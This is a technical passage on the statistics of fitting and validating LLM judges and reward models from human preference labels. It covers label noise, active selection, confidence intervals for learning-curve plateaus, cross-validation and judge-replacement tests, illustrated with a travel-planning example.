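When people disagree because their tastes differ, q is the share of users who prefer the more popular plan in a pair, rather than anyone's accuracy. An evaluator that gives everyone the same answer can agree with at most that share of users. One that takes into account whether the user is a backpacker or a business traveller could exceed this ceiling, which would be impossible if the disagreement were random error.

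A team can tell the two apart by asking the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same comparisons again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. By the formula above, an evaluator that always predicted each person's settled preference would match a single choice about 80% of the time. This figure is rough because the sample was small and people could also answer "about the same". Still, much of the disagreement between two raters could occur even if they had the same taste.

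The researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better", because slight preferences were less consistent. This reduces noise in the test labels but excludes close calls.

### Noise in the test labels

If an evaluator picks the truly preferred plan with probability e, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters', its measured agreement with single labels is

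½ + ½ × (2e − 1) × (2q − 1)

With q at 0.84, an evaluator that improves from 80% to 90% appears to improve from 70% to 77%. Noise in the test labels lowers and flattens the whole learning curve, but it doesn't change the number of training labels at which the curve bends.

Noise can also make a judge look as good as a person. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper compared their majority answer with Claude 3 Sonnet's, using Krippendorff's alpha among other measures.

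| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion created by the uncertain items. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement on that item is zero, but a third answer chosen by coin flip always matches one of them. Enough items like this can give even random answers a fairly high agreement score.

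The comparison over all items also favours the judge because it compares the judge with a majority vote, which is less noisy than the individual labels behind the human figure. The 1.00 in the second row only reflects the researchers' choice of unanimous items, so the judge's 89% on those items is more informative. Five people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, so most of the remaining 11% are probably the judge's errors, which a better evaluator could correct. A team that suspects it has reached the ceiling could plot a separate learning curve for unanimous items. Those items are easier than average, so the curve wouldn't show how the evaluator handles items that divide people.

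### When more than one answer is reasonable

A rater might think that both "yes" and "no" are fair answers to "Is this itinerary relaxed?" but have to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate this effect from lapses of attention and from real differences in interpretation:

observed answers = F × E × θ

Here θ gives the share of raters who consider each set of answers reasonable, E describes raters' slips, and F describes how raters choose when several answers seem reasonable. The model assumes E and F are the same for all raters.

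Suppose 40% of users think only "yes" is reasonable, 20% think only "no" is, and 40% accept either. If users in the last group answer "yes" a quarter of the time, half of all answers are "yes". A judge that interprets the itinerary as users do, but outputs "yes" three quarters of the time when either answer is acceptable, would output "yes" 70% of the time overall. Calibrating the judge on these labels would raise its agreement with people by matching how often they choose "yes" when either answer is acceptable, without improving how it interprets itineraries.

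The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels, where raters had to pick one answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using labels where raters could mark every reasonable answer. Collecting more forced-choice labels wouldn't fix this, because they don't record which other answers the rater would have accepted.

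### Noise in the training labels

Mistakes in the training labels mainly raise the number a team needs. Code a label as +1 if the rater prefers the first plan and −1 otherwise. If a random share p of labels flips, the average label for a pair shrinks from y to

(1 − p)y − py = (1 − 2p)y

The covariance between each metric and the labels shrinks by the same factor, while the chance error in measuring it stays at about 1/√N. To restore the original balance between signal and error, the team has to multiply N by

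1 / (1 − 2p)²

| Labels flipped | Multiply the number of labels by | 80 labels are worth | 100,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 51 | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 29 | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 13 | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 3 | 4,000 |

Ordinary raters' mistakes already raise the number of labels a team needs. If each rater is right 84% of the time, the error rate p is 0.16 and the team needs 2.2 times as many labels as it would with perfect raters.

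Flipping labels at random with probability p doesn't change which plan wins more often, as long as p is below one half. The evaluator should therefore reach the same plateau, but it will need more labels to get there. More labels don't correct systematic mistakes. If raters reward length when they mean to reward detail, the evaluator will learn to reward length more precisely as labels are added.

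Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in their four preference datasets. They report that reward models' performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped, which seems to contradict the sixfold increase. But at 30%, their models kept only 78.9% to 95.4% of their peak accuracy. Since guessing gives 50%, a model that peaked at 70% and kept 78.9% of that would be about 55% accurate, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

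The models that held up well had more labels than they needed. Dividing 100,000 labels by 6.25 removes about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds one point of accuracy, a model at 70% falls to 67.4%, which is 96% of its peak. Flipped labels do more damage in a small dataset. In the earlier example with 30 metrics and a best possible correlation of 0.5, flipping 30% of 80 labels halves the expected correlation, from 0.32 to 0.16. With 20,000 labels, it falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. For the travel team, 37 ratings with 30% flipped would be about as useful as six correct ones.

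The rule doesn't fully explain Shen and colleagues' results. Under the rule, flipping 30% of the labels should be like keeping 16% of the data. Their models needed only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, so they should have kept roughly 95% of that accuracy after the flips, but they kept 78.9% to 92.7%. A large model can memorise wrong labels, which the rule doesn't account for, so it may be best to treat 6.25 times as many labels as the minimum needed to offset the flips.

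Flipped labels also made the reward models less confident, as expected. If everyone prefers plan A but 30% of labels are wrong, A wins 70% of the comparisons in the data. On UltraFeedback, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies shrank from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models had been overconfident. A team that acts only on confident scores will notice this change even if the ranking hardly moves.

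### More items or more ratings per item?

Suppose the travel team can pay for 300 ratings from people who are each right 84% of the time. It could have 300 pairs rated once each, or 100 pairs rated three times each and use the majority vote as the label.

A label that is right 84% of the time is worth (2 × 0.84 − 1)², or about 0.46 of a perfect one, so labeling 300 pairs once each gives the equivalent of 138 perfect labels. Labeling 100 pairs three times each and taking the majority gives the equivalent of only 74, because each majority label is right about 93% of the time and is worth 0.74 of a perfect one. Labeling new pairs is therefore nearly twice as useful for fitting as repeating labels. New pairs also cover more kinds of request, which this calculation leaves out.

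With these numbers, repeating ratings is worthwhile only if preparing a new pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as rating it. That could happen if an agent has to run for an hour to produce each output, but generating another travel plan probably costs less than having someone read it.

For testing, the team needs some repeated ratings to estimate the ceiling, and a small number gives only a rough estimate. If 100 pairs get two ratings each and the raters agree on 73, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 64% to 82%. Under the equal-difficulty assumption, that puts the ceiling between 77% and 90%.

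The choice of rater also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that estimate each rater's reliability and jointly choose which pair to label and who labels it. By the rule above, one label from someone who is right 95% of the time is worth about three from someone who is right 75% of the time. But these methods can score a rater with unusual tastes as unreliable, so the team may end up excluding some of its users.

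### Which pairs teach the most?

Active selection means letting the current evaluator help choose what people label next. Comparing a superb plan with a terrible one seems wasteful because the answer is obvious. The evaluator also learns little from a comparison of two nearly identical plans, even if they are hard to rank.

For a reward model with a single feature, the Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. If the two outputs differ by x on that feature, and the first wins with probability P, the information in one label is

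P(1 − P) × x²

The first part is largest for a tie, but a tie here requires x to be zero. The product peaks when P is about 92%, so the most informative pair has a fairly clear winner. With several features, a pair can be both close and informative. For example, if one plan is much cheaper and the other much more realistic, a label shows how users weigh price against realism.

Shen and colleagues tried the simplest version of this idea by training on pairs whose answers had dissimilar text. These pairs often beat a random sample of the same size for their 350-million-parameter model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied the information formula itself to the last layer of a reward model. They report better labelling efficiency than with other selection methods, especially when they also compared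 answers to different prompts. According to the statistical review, such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and nobody has fully studied how good those approximations are.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties. Their simpler method estimates the score difference for each pair, with a margin of error, and picks the pair with the largest value of

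margin of error − |estimated difference|

If one pair has an estimated difference of 3 ± 2 and another 0.2 ± 0.8, the method picks the second to label, because the first pair's winner is already clear despite its wider margin of error. In a constructed example with d unrelated comparisons, one of which is nearly tied with a true difference of ε, a standard method needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while this method needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With ten comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 labels against 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

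The saving is large because the goal is to identify the better output in every pair, but agreement with people improves much less. At a true difference of 0.1, users prefer the better output only 52.5% of the time, so identifying it correctly can raise agreement on that pair by at most five points. Zhao and Jun also report that their methods beat existing ones on real preference data in reward-model accuracy and best-of-n selection.

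### Does active selection beat random choice?

Melikidze and colleagues made the broadest comparison. For each prompt, they generated answers with 30 language models and used a selection method to pick two for an LLM judge to label. They then trained a new reward model on the labeled pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the untrained model scored 0.290.

| Method | Which two answers it picks | Gain in score |
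|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 |
| DRTS | One likely to be good and one likely to be bad | +0.312 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.297 |
| Random | Any two | +0.278 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its toughest rival | +0.230 |
| DTS | Two answers that could each be the best | +0.224 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 as significant. By that standard, the two methods that select for large gaps do better than random choice, InfoMax does about the same, and the two that select for the best answers do worse. These two often pair strong answers with each other, which gives the reward model little contrast to learn from.

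For language models fine-tuned on the preferences, active selection needs as little as one-sixth of the data, according to the abstract. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs, one third fewer, to match the full dataset of about 60,000. On prompts from Skywork's dataset, which its developers had curated for reward models, the original pairs were better than the actively selected ones.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) also found that active selection helped, in this case for a model that scores each step of a solution. Training on 256,000 actively selected items gave consistently better results than training on 256,000 items drawn at random from a pool of over a million. Because both sets were the same size, the comparison doesn't show how many labels selection would save. The result also may not carry over to preferences, since whether a step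 is correct has a more definite answer than which travel plan someone prefers.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, tested active selection while training language models directly on preferences and found almost no improvement over random choice, though each round took about 20 times as long. The method also looked for large gaps, but all the candidate answers came from the model in training, so there may have been few large gaps to find. Active selection did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The experiments trained models that write answers and tried only one selection strategy, so they are indirect evidence about evaluators.

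In both studies, models supplied the preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test on simulated control tasks with labels from many real people, in which none of its active methods beat their random versions. In the main experiments, which used perfectly consistent artificial labels, the paper's own active method matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks. With real people, a method that seeks out uncertainty may keep finding pairs on which they disagree, and more labels won't settle those disagreements.

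For the travel team, I would start by choosing randomly from a varied set of requests. Variety seems to matter more than a clever selection method. When Melikidze and colleagues always compared the same two Qwen models, the reward model gained only 0.100.

### Adding synthetic labels

The comparison of the two Qwen models used no labels. Melikidze and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and this gave about a third of the gain from random pairs labeled by an LLM judge. Synthetic preferences can therefore teach a reward model something. But these experiments used only synthetic preferences, so we can't tell from them how many human labels they can replace when a team mixes the two.

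A simple calculation suggests a limit. With N human labels, the error in each metric's covariance has a variance of about 1/N. With unlimited labels from a language model, the chance error disappears, but a bias b remains because the model's tastes differ from the users'. The best weighted average of the two estimates has an expected squared error of

1 / (N + 1/b²)

If b is 0.1, the synthetic labels are worth 100 human ones, whether the team generates ten thousand or ten million. They would more than double the value of 80 human labels but add only 10% to the value of 1,000. The team also needs to know b to choose the right weights, and it can estimate b only from human labels. With 80 human labels, the chance error in each covariance is about 0.11, slightly larger than the bias the team is trying to measure.

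## How many more labels does it take to show that agreement has levelled off?

An evaluator may stop improving at 80 labels, but a team can need thousands of held-out labels to show that it has.

### The error in one measurement

If an evaluator prefers the same output as people on a share p of n held-out pairs, the 95% interval for its true accuracy extends this far either way:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

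At 75% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 8.5 points with 100 labels and plus or minus 2.7 points with 1,000. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many labels, so narrowing it to plus or minus 1 point takes about 7,200.

Kendall's tau has a simple formula for the case where the evaluator's scores are unrelated to the human ratings. Without ties, the standard deviation of tau over n items is

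√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

With 100 items, the standard error of tau is about 0.07 for an evaluator whose scores are unrelated to the human labels, so such an evaluator gets a tau above 0.13 or below -0.13 about one time in twenty. The standard error is similar when the true tau is as modest as those in the AutoMetrics results.

A team can also use the bootstrap, which works for any measure of agreement. The team draws n items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the agreement. It does this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

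These intervals can be very wide. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the agreement between people and ROUGE-2, a word-overlap metric. People had judged 1,600 summaries, covering 100 documents for each of 16 systems. But the paper tested whether ROUGE-2 ranked the systems as people did, so it averaged the scores for each system, which left only 16 data points.

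Deutsch and colleagues narrowed the intervals by an average of 51% on that dataset, and 16% on another, without collecting any more labels. They ran the automatic metrics on all 11,490 test documents instead of only the 100 that people had judged. The travel team could do the same when it compares versions of its assistant, because an evaluator can score thousands of plans cheaply.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same items

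A plateau is a claim about the difference between evaluators. Suppose one fitted on 80 labels gets 75% of test pairs right and one fitted on 160 gets 76%. If the team tests both on the same pairs, those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let D be the share of pairs that only one of them gets right, and g the gain in accuracy. The standard error of the measured gain is then

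√((D − g²) / n)

and the number of labels needed to detect the gain is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / g² = 7.85 × D / g²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With D at 10%, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 7,800 labels.

| Gain to detect | Same items, D = 5% | Same items, D = 10% | Same items, D = 20% | Separate items for each evaluator |
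|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 | 58,000 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 | 14,300 |
| 4 points | 250 | 490 | 980 | 3,500 |

Testing both evaluators on the same items requires fewer labels, partly because each label tests both evaluators but mainly because they share mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, D, the share of pairs on which exactly one evaluator is right, would be about 37%, and the error would be as large as with separate test sets. D is usually much lower because two evaluators built by the same method tend to fail on the same difficult pairs.

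### Showing that there is no gain

A team that tests on 500 pairs and finds no significant gain hasn't shown that agreement has levelled off. With D at 10%, this test would miss a real 1-point gain about 89% of the time.

To show a plateau, the team has to choose the smallest gain that matters, m, and get the upper end of the interval for the gain below it. If the true gain is g, an 80% chance of success takes about

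n = 7.85 × D / (m − g)²

With m at 1 point and D at 10%, this is again 7,800 labels if the true gain is zero. If the true gain is half a point, the number rises to 31,000, because the gap between the true gain and m is half as wide and the upper half of the interval has to fit inside it. A team that would ignore any gain under 3 points needs only about 870 labels if the true gain is zero.

By the same arithmetic, determining a curve's shape also takes many test pairs. The invented power law and logarithmic line have the same tau at 80 labels and differ by 0.034 at 320, or about 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. With D at 10%, telling them apart takes about 2,700 test pairs, over eight times the number of labels used for fitting.

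### Published plateaus

For sentence simplification, the evidence for a plateau in AutoMetrics is a comparison of 80 labels with 160. At most 200 items remain for testing, so the standard deviation of tau is at least 0.048 by the formula above. If using the same test items gives the errors at the two sizes a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the gain extends about 0.06 either side of the estimate. The invented logarithmic line would rise by only 0.033 between those sizes, so Ryan and colleagues can't rule out continued growth on this task, however many training sets they averaged over.

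The datasets for chatbot answers and code edits are large enough to test on 1,000 items or more. By the same calculation, the interval would be less than ±0.03, and the logarithmic line would rise by 0.10 between 80 and 640 labels. Test-set error is therefore a smaller problem for these datasets than the scatter between training sets.

The test sets contain at most 43 product descriptions and 35 travel plans, so sampling error alone makes the main AutoMetrics taus for those tasks uncertain by ±0.2 or more. The published figures are ±0.05 and ±0.08.

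*JudgeProfile* has a much larger test set, with the same 11,765 pairs used for every method and number of labels. With D at 10%, a set this size could reliably detect a gain of 0.8 points, so results across all 17 collections can support the paper's standard of less than 1 point per doubling. A single collection has only about 690 test pairs on average, which raises the smallest detectable gain to about 3.4 points.

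*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also compares two methods. One fine-tunes all of a judge's weights, and the other leaves the judge unchanged and trains a probe, a small model that takes the judge's internal signals as input. Both use the same 3,349 labels for fitting and the same 590 items for testing. Because the methods are so different, their mistakes probably overlap less, and if D is 20%, the test can reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more.

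### A procedure for measuring the curve

A team that wants to measure its own plateau could do the following:

1. Choose the smallest gain that matters before seeing any results, and use it to set the size of the test set.
2. Set aside one random test set, keeping all the outputs for a request together.
3. Fit the evaluator on 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 labels. Doubling spaces the sizes evenly on a logarithmic axis.
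4. Repeat each size with at least ten random draws from a much larger pool. Within each draw, build the set of 80 by adding 40 labels to the set of 40, which removes some of the chance differences between sizes.
5. Fit both a power law with a limit and a logarithmic line to the average results. Refit them on bootstrap samples of the test items and the draws to see how much the predictions vary.
6. Conclude that agreement has levelled off only if the upper end of the interval for the next doubling's gain is below the smallest gain that matters under both curves.

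Ten draws may be too few. If results at each size have a standard deviation of 2 points across draws, and draws at different sizes are independent, the average gain over ten draws has a standard error of 0.9 points. Detecting a 1-point gain would take about 63 draws. Extra draws from the same pool take more computing time but no new labels.

The fitted limit is a poor guide to whether the curve has levelled off. The invented power law has taus of 0.333, 0.353 and 0.366 at 80, 160 and 320 labels. A power law through the three unrounded points has a limit of 0.40. If the last measurement is 0.005 too high, the fitted limit rises to 0.84, and if it is 0.005 too low, the limit falls to 0.37. With the same errors, the predicted gain from the next doubling varies much less, between 0.004 and 0.018. That gain is also more useful to a team deciding whether to buy more labels.

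A team can more easily check whether a small set of labels does nearly as well as all the available data. With 100 training items, the calibration method that Lyu and colleagues tested came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three benchmarks in their label-budget study, and achieved at least 95% of the improvement that the full data gave. This comparison doesn't show the effect of adding data beyond the full set, but the team can weigh the measured gap against the cost of labels.

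### Cross-validation

When a team has only a few hundred labels, a separate test set takes labels that it needs for fitting the evaluator. Cross-validation lets the team use every label for both fitting and testing. In the five-fold version, a team with 200 labelled plans divides them into five groups of 40, called folds. It fits the evaluator on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once.

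The average of the five results estimates the agreement of an evaluator fitted on 160 labels, so it slightly underestimates the agreement of one fitted on all 200. The team has to repeat the whole fitting process for each fold, including the choice of metrics or prompt. If the team picks the best five of 30 metrics using all 200 labels and then cross-validates only the weights, every test fold has already influenced the choice of metrics.

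The team should calculate tau within each fold and average the five values, because the five evaluators may use different scales. A plan that scores 0.7 with one evaluator may be worse than a plan that scores 0.6 with another.

The folds aren't independent. Any two training sets share 120 of their 160 labels, and each plan is in the test set once and in a training set four times, so an unusual group of plans can affect several results together. If each pair of the five results has a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error of their average is 1.34 times what a team would calculate if it assumed the folds were independent. One round of cross-validation gives no reliable estimate of this correlation, and shuffling the plans into new folds adds no new labels. Cross-validation is good for choosing settings, but an interval calculated from the spread of five folds can easily make a plateau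 look more certain than it is.

### Using fewer labels for validation

Some methods reduce the number of human labels needed to check a judge, but they measure different things, and none of them alone shows that agreement has levelled off.

A team measuring how closely a fixed judge agrees with people can choose more carefully which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) starts with 300 outputs that the judge and several other language models have all scored. It draws 20 random subsets, each with as many outputs as people can label. It then calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models on each subset, and keeps the subset whose agreement is closest to that for all 300 outputs. People label only that subset. If the judge's tau with the other models is 0.50 overall, 0.62 on one subset and 0.49 on another, the second subset is the better choice.

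With 5 to 50 human labels, this reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it took 32.5% fewer labels on average to reach a given error. The two figures are consistent, because reducing the error by 18.7% with random selection normally takes about 1.5 times as many labels. The largest saving was on medical texts, where 25 labels estimated one of the agreement measures as accurately as 50 randomly selected labels. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, the 25 labels saved would have cost $1,041.67.

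However, Metric Match had a smaller error than random selection in only 53.8% of single trials, and a team normally gets one trial. With 50 labels, it had the smaller error in 46.5% to 52.8% of trials, depending on the measure. The method is also designed to give a good single estimate rather than a valid interval, and the interval formulas for random samples don't apply to a subset chosen this way. It would be awkward for a learning curve, because each new evaluator could need a different subset, and the team would lose the benefit of a shared test set.

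If the team instead wants to know whether a judge can replace a human rater, it can use the alternative annotator test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, which means 150 to 300 labels. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's labels, and the judge's, with everyone else's. Suppose two raters give a plan 4, the left-out rater gives it 3, and the judge gives it 4. The judge does better on that plan. It beats the left-out rater if a significance test shows that

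share of items where the judge does at least as well > share where the person does at least as well − ε

The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The margin ε allows for the judge being cheaper, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A margin of 0.2 is generous, because a judge that does worse than an expert on 25% of items and better on 15% could still count as beating that expert, given somewhat more than 100 items.

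With ε at 0.2, the best judge for each dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items, and in half the cases with fewer than 50. With ε at 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items. In three datasets, it failed regardless of the number of items.

The raters must all label the same items, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. At the recommended setting, a judge passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. In simulations, judges that were more accurate than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time.

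Omar and colleagues also tested 18 language models on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 when each model could use its best prompting technique. The second figure is probably too high, because a model with up to five attempts on the same items has more chances to pass by luck. The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree. In the simulations, even random answers began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is above 0.2.

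A judge can pass either test while its learning curve is still rising. For example, a judge fitted on 80 labels could already be as good as a typical rater and still improve with 800. A judge could also level off without ever passing.

Finally, a team may care less about the judge than about the AI system it scores. If a judge approves 70% of travel plans, the share that people would approve may be different. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a small set of human labels to correct the figure:

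corrected score = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p̂ is the share of plans the judge approves, q₁ is the share of good plans it approves, and q₀ is the share of bad plans it rejects. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.7, an approval rate of 70% becomes a corrected score of 67%.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels make the interval for the corrected score less than 0.1 wide. But in that example the judge approves 30% of all outputs and wrongly approves 30% of bad ones, so the corrected score is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. For the travel plans above, their variance formula gives about 540 labels, split equally between good and bad plans. If people simply rated a random sample of plans, about 340 labels would be enough.

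The correction is therefore worthwhile only with an accurate judge. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected score can have a smaller error than direct human rating with the same number of labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A weaker judge could still save labels if the team reuses one labelled set for many versions of its assistant. The correction remains valid when the share of good plans changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A new model's subtler mistakes could change those rates.

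### Splitting 200 labels

Suppose the travel team has 200 rated plans and its evaluator's tau follows the invented power law, 0.40 − 0.6/√N. The last column of this table is 1.96 times tau's standard deviation, calculated with the formula above.

| Labels for fitting | Labels for testing | Expected tau | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 0.305 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 120 | 0.333 | 0.12 |
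| 120 | 80 | 0.345 | 0.15 |
| 160 | 40 | 0.353 | 0.22 |

Fitting on 80 labels and testing on 120 is a reasonable choice. Compared with fitting on 160, it lowers tau by about 0.02, or one percentage point of accuracy, and nearly halves the interval. The team can choose its settings by cross-validation within the 80 labels and leave the other 120 untouched until the end.

If the measured tau is 0.33, the team can be fairly confident that the true value is between 0.21 and 0.45, so the evaluator is clearly better than chance. But the team can't tell whether agreement has levelled off. Going from 40 labels to 80 should raise tau by 0.028, but even if both are measured on the same 120 plans, the interval for that gain would extend nearly 0.08 either way, assuming the errors at the two sizes have a correlation of 0.8.

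After the test, the team can refit the evaluator on all 200 labels. The power law predicts a tau of 0.358 for the new version. No held-out labels remain to test it on, but the team can use the earlier measurement as a slightly low estimate.
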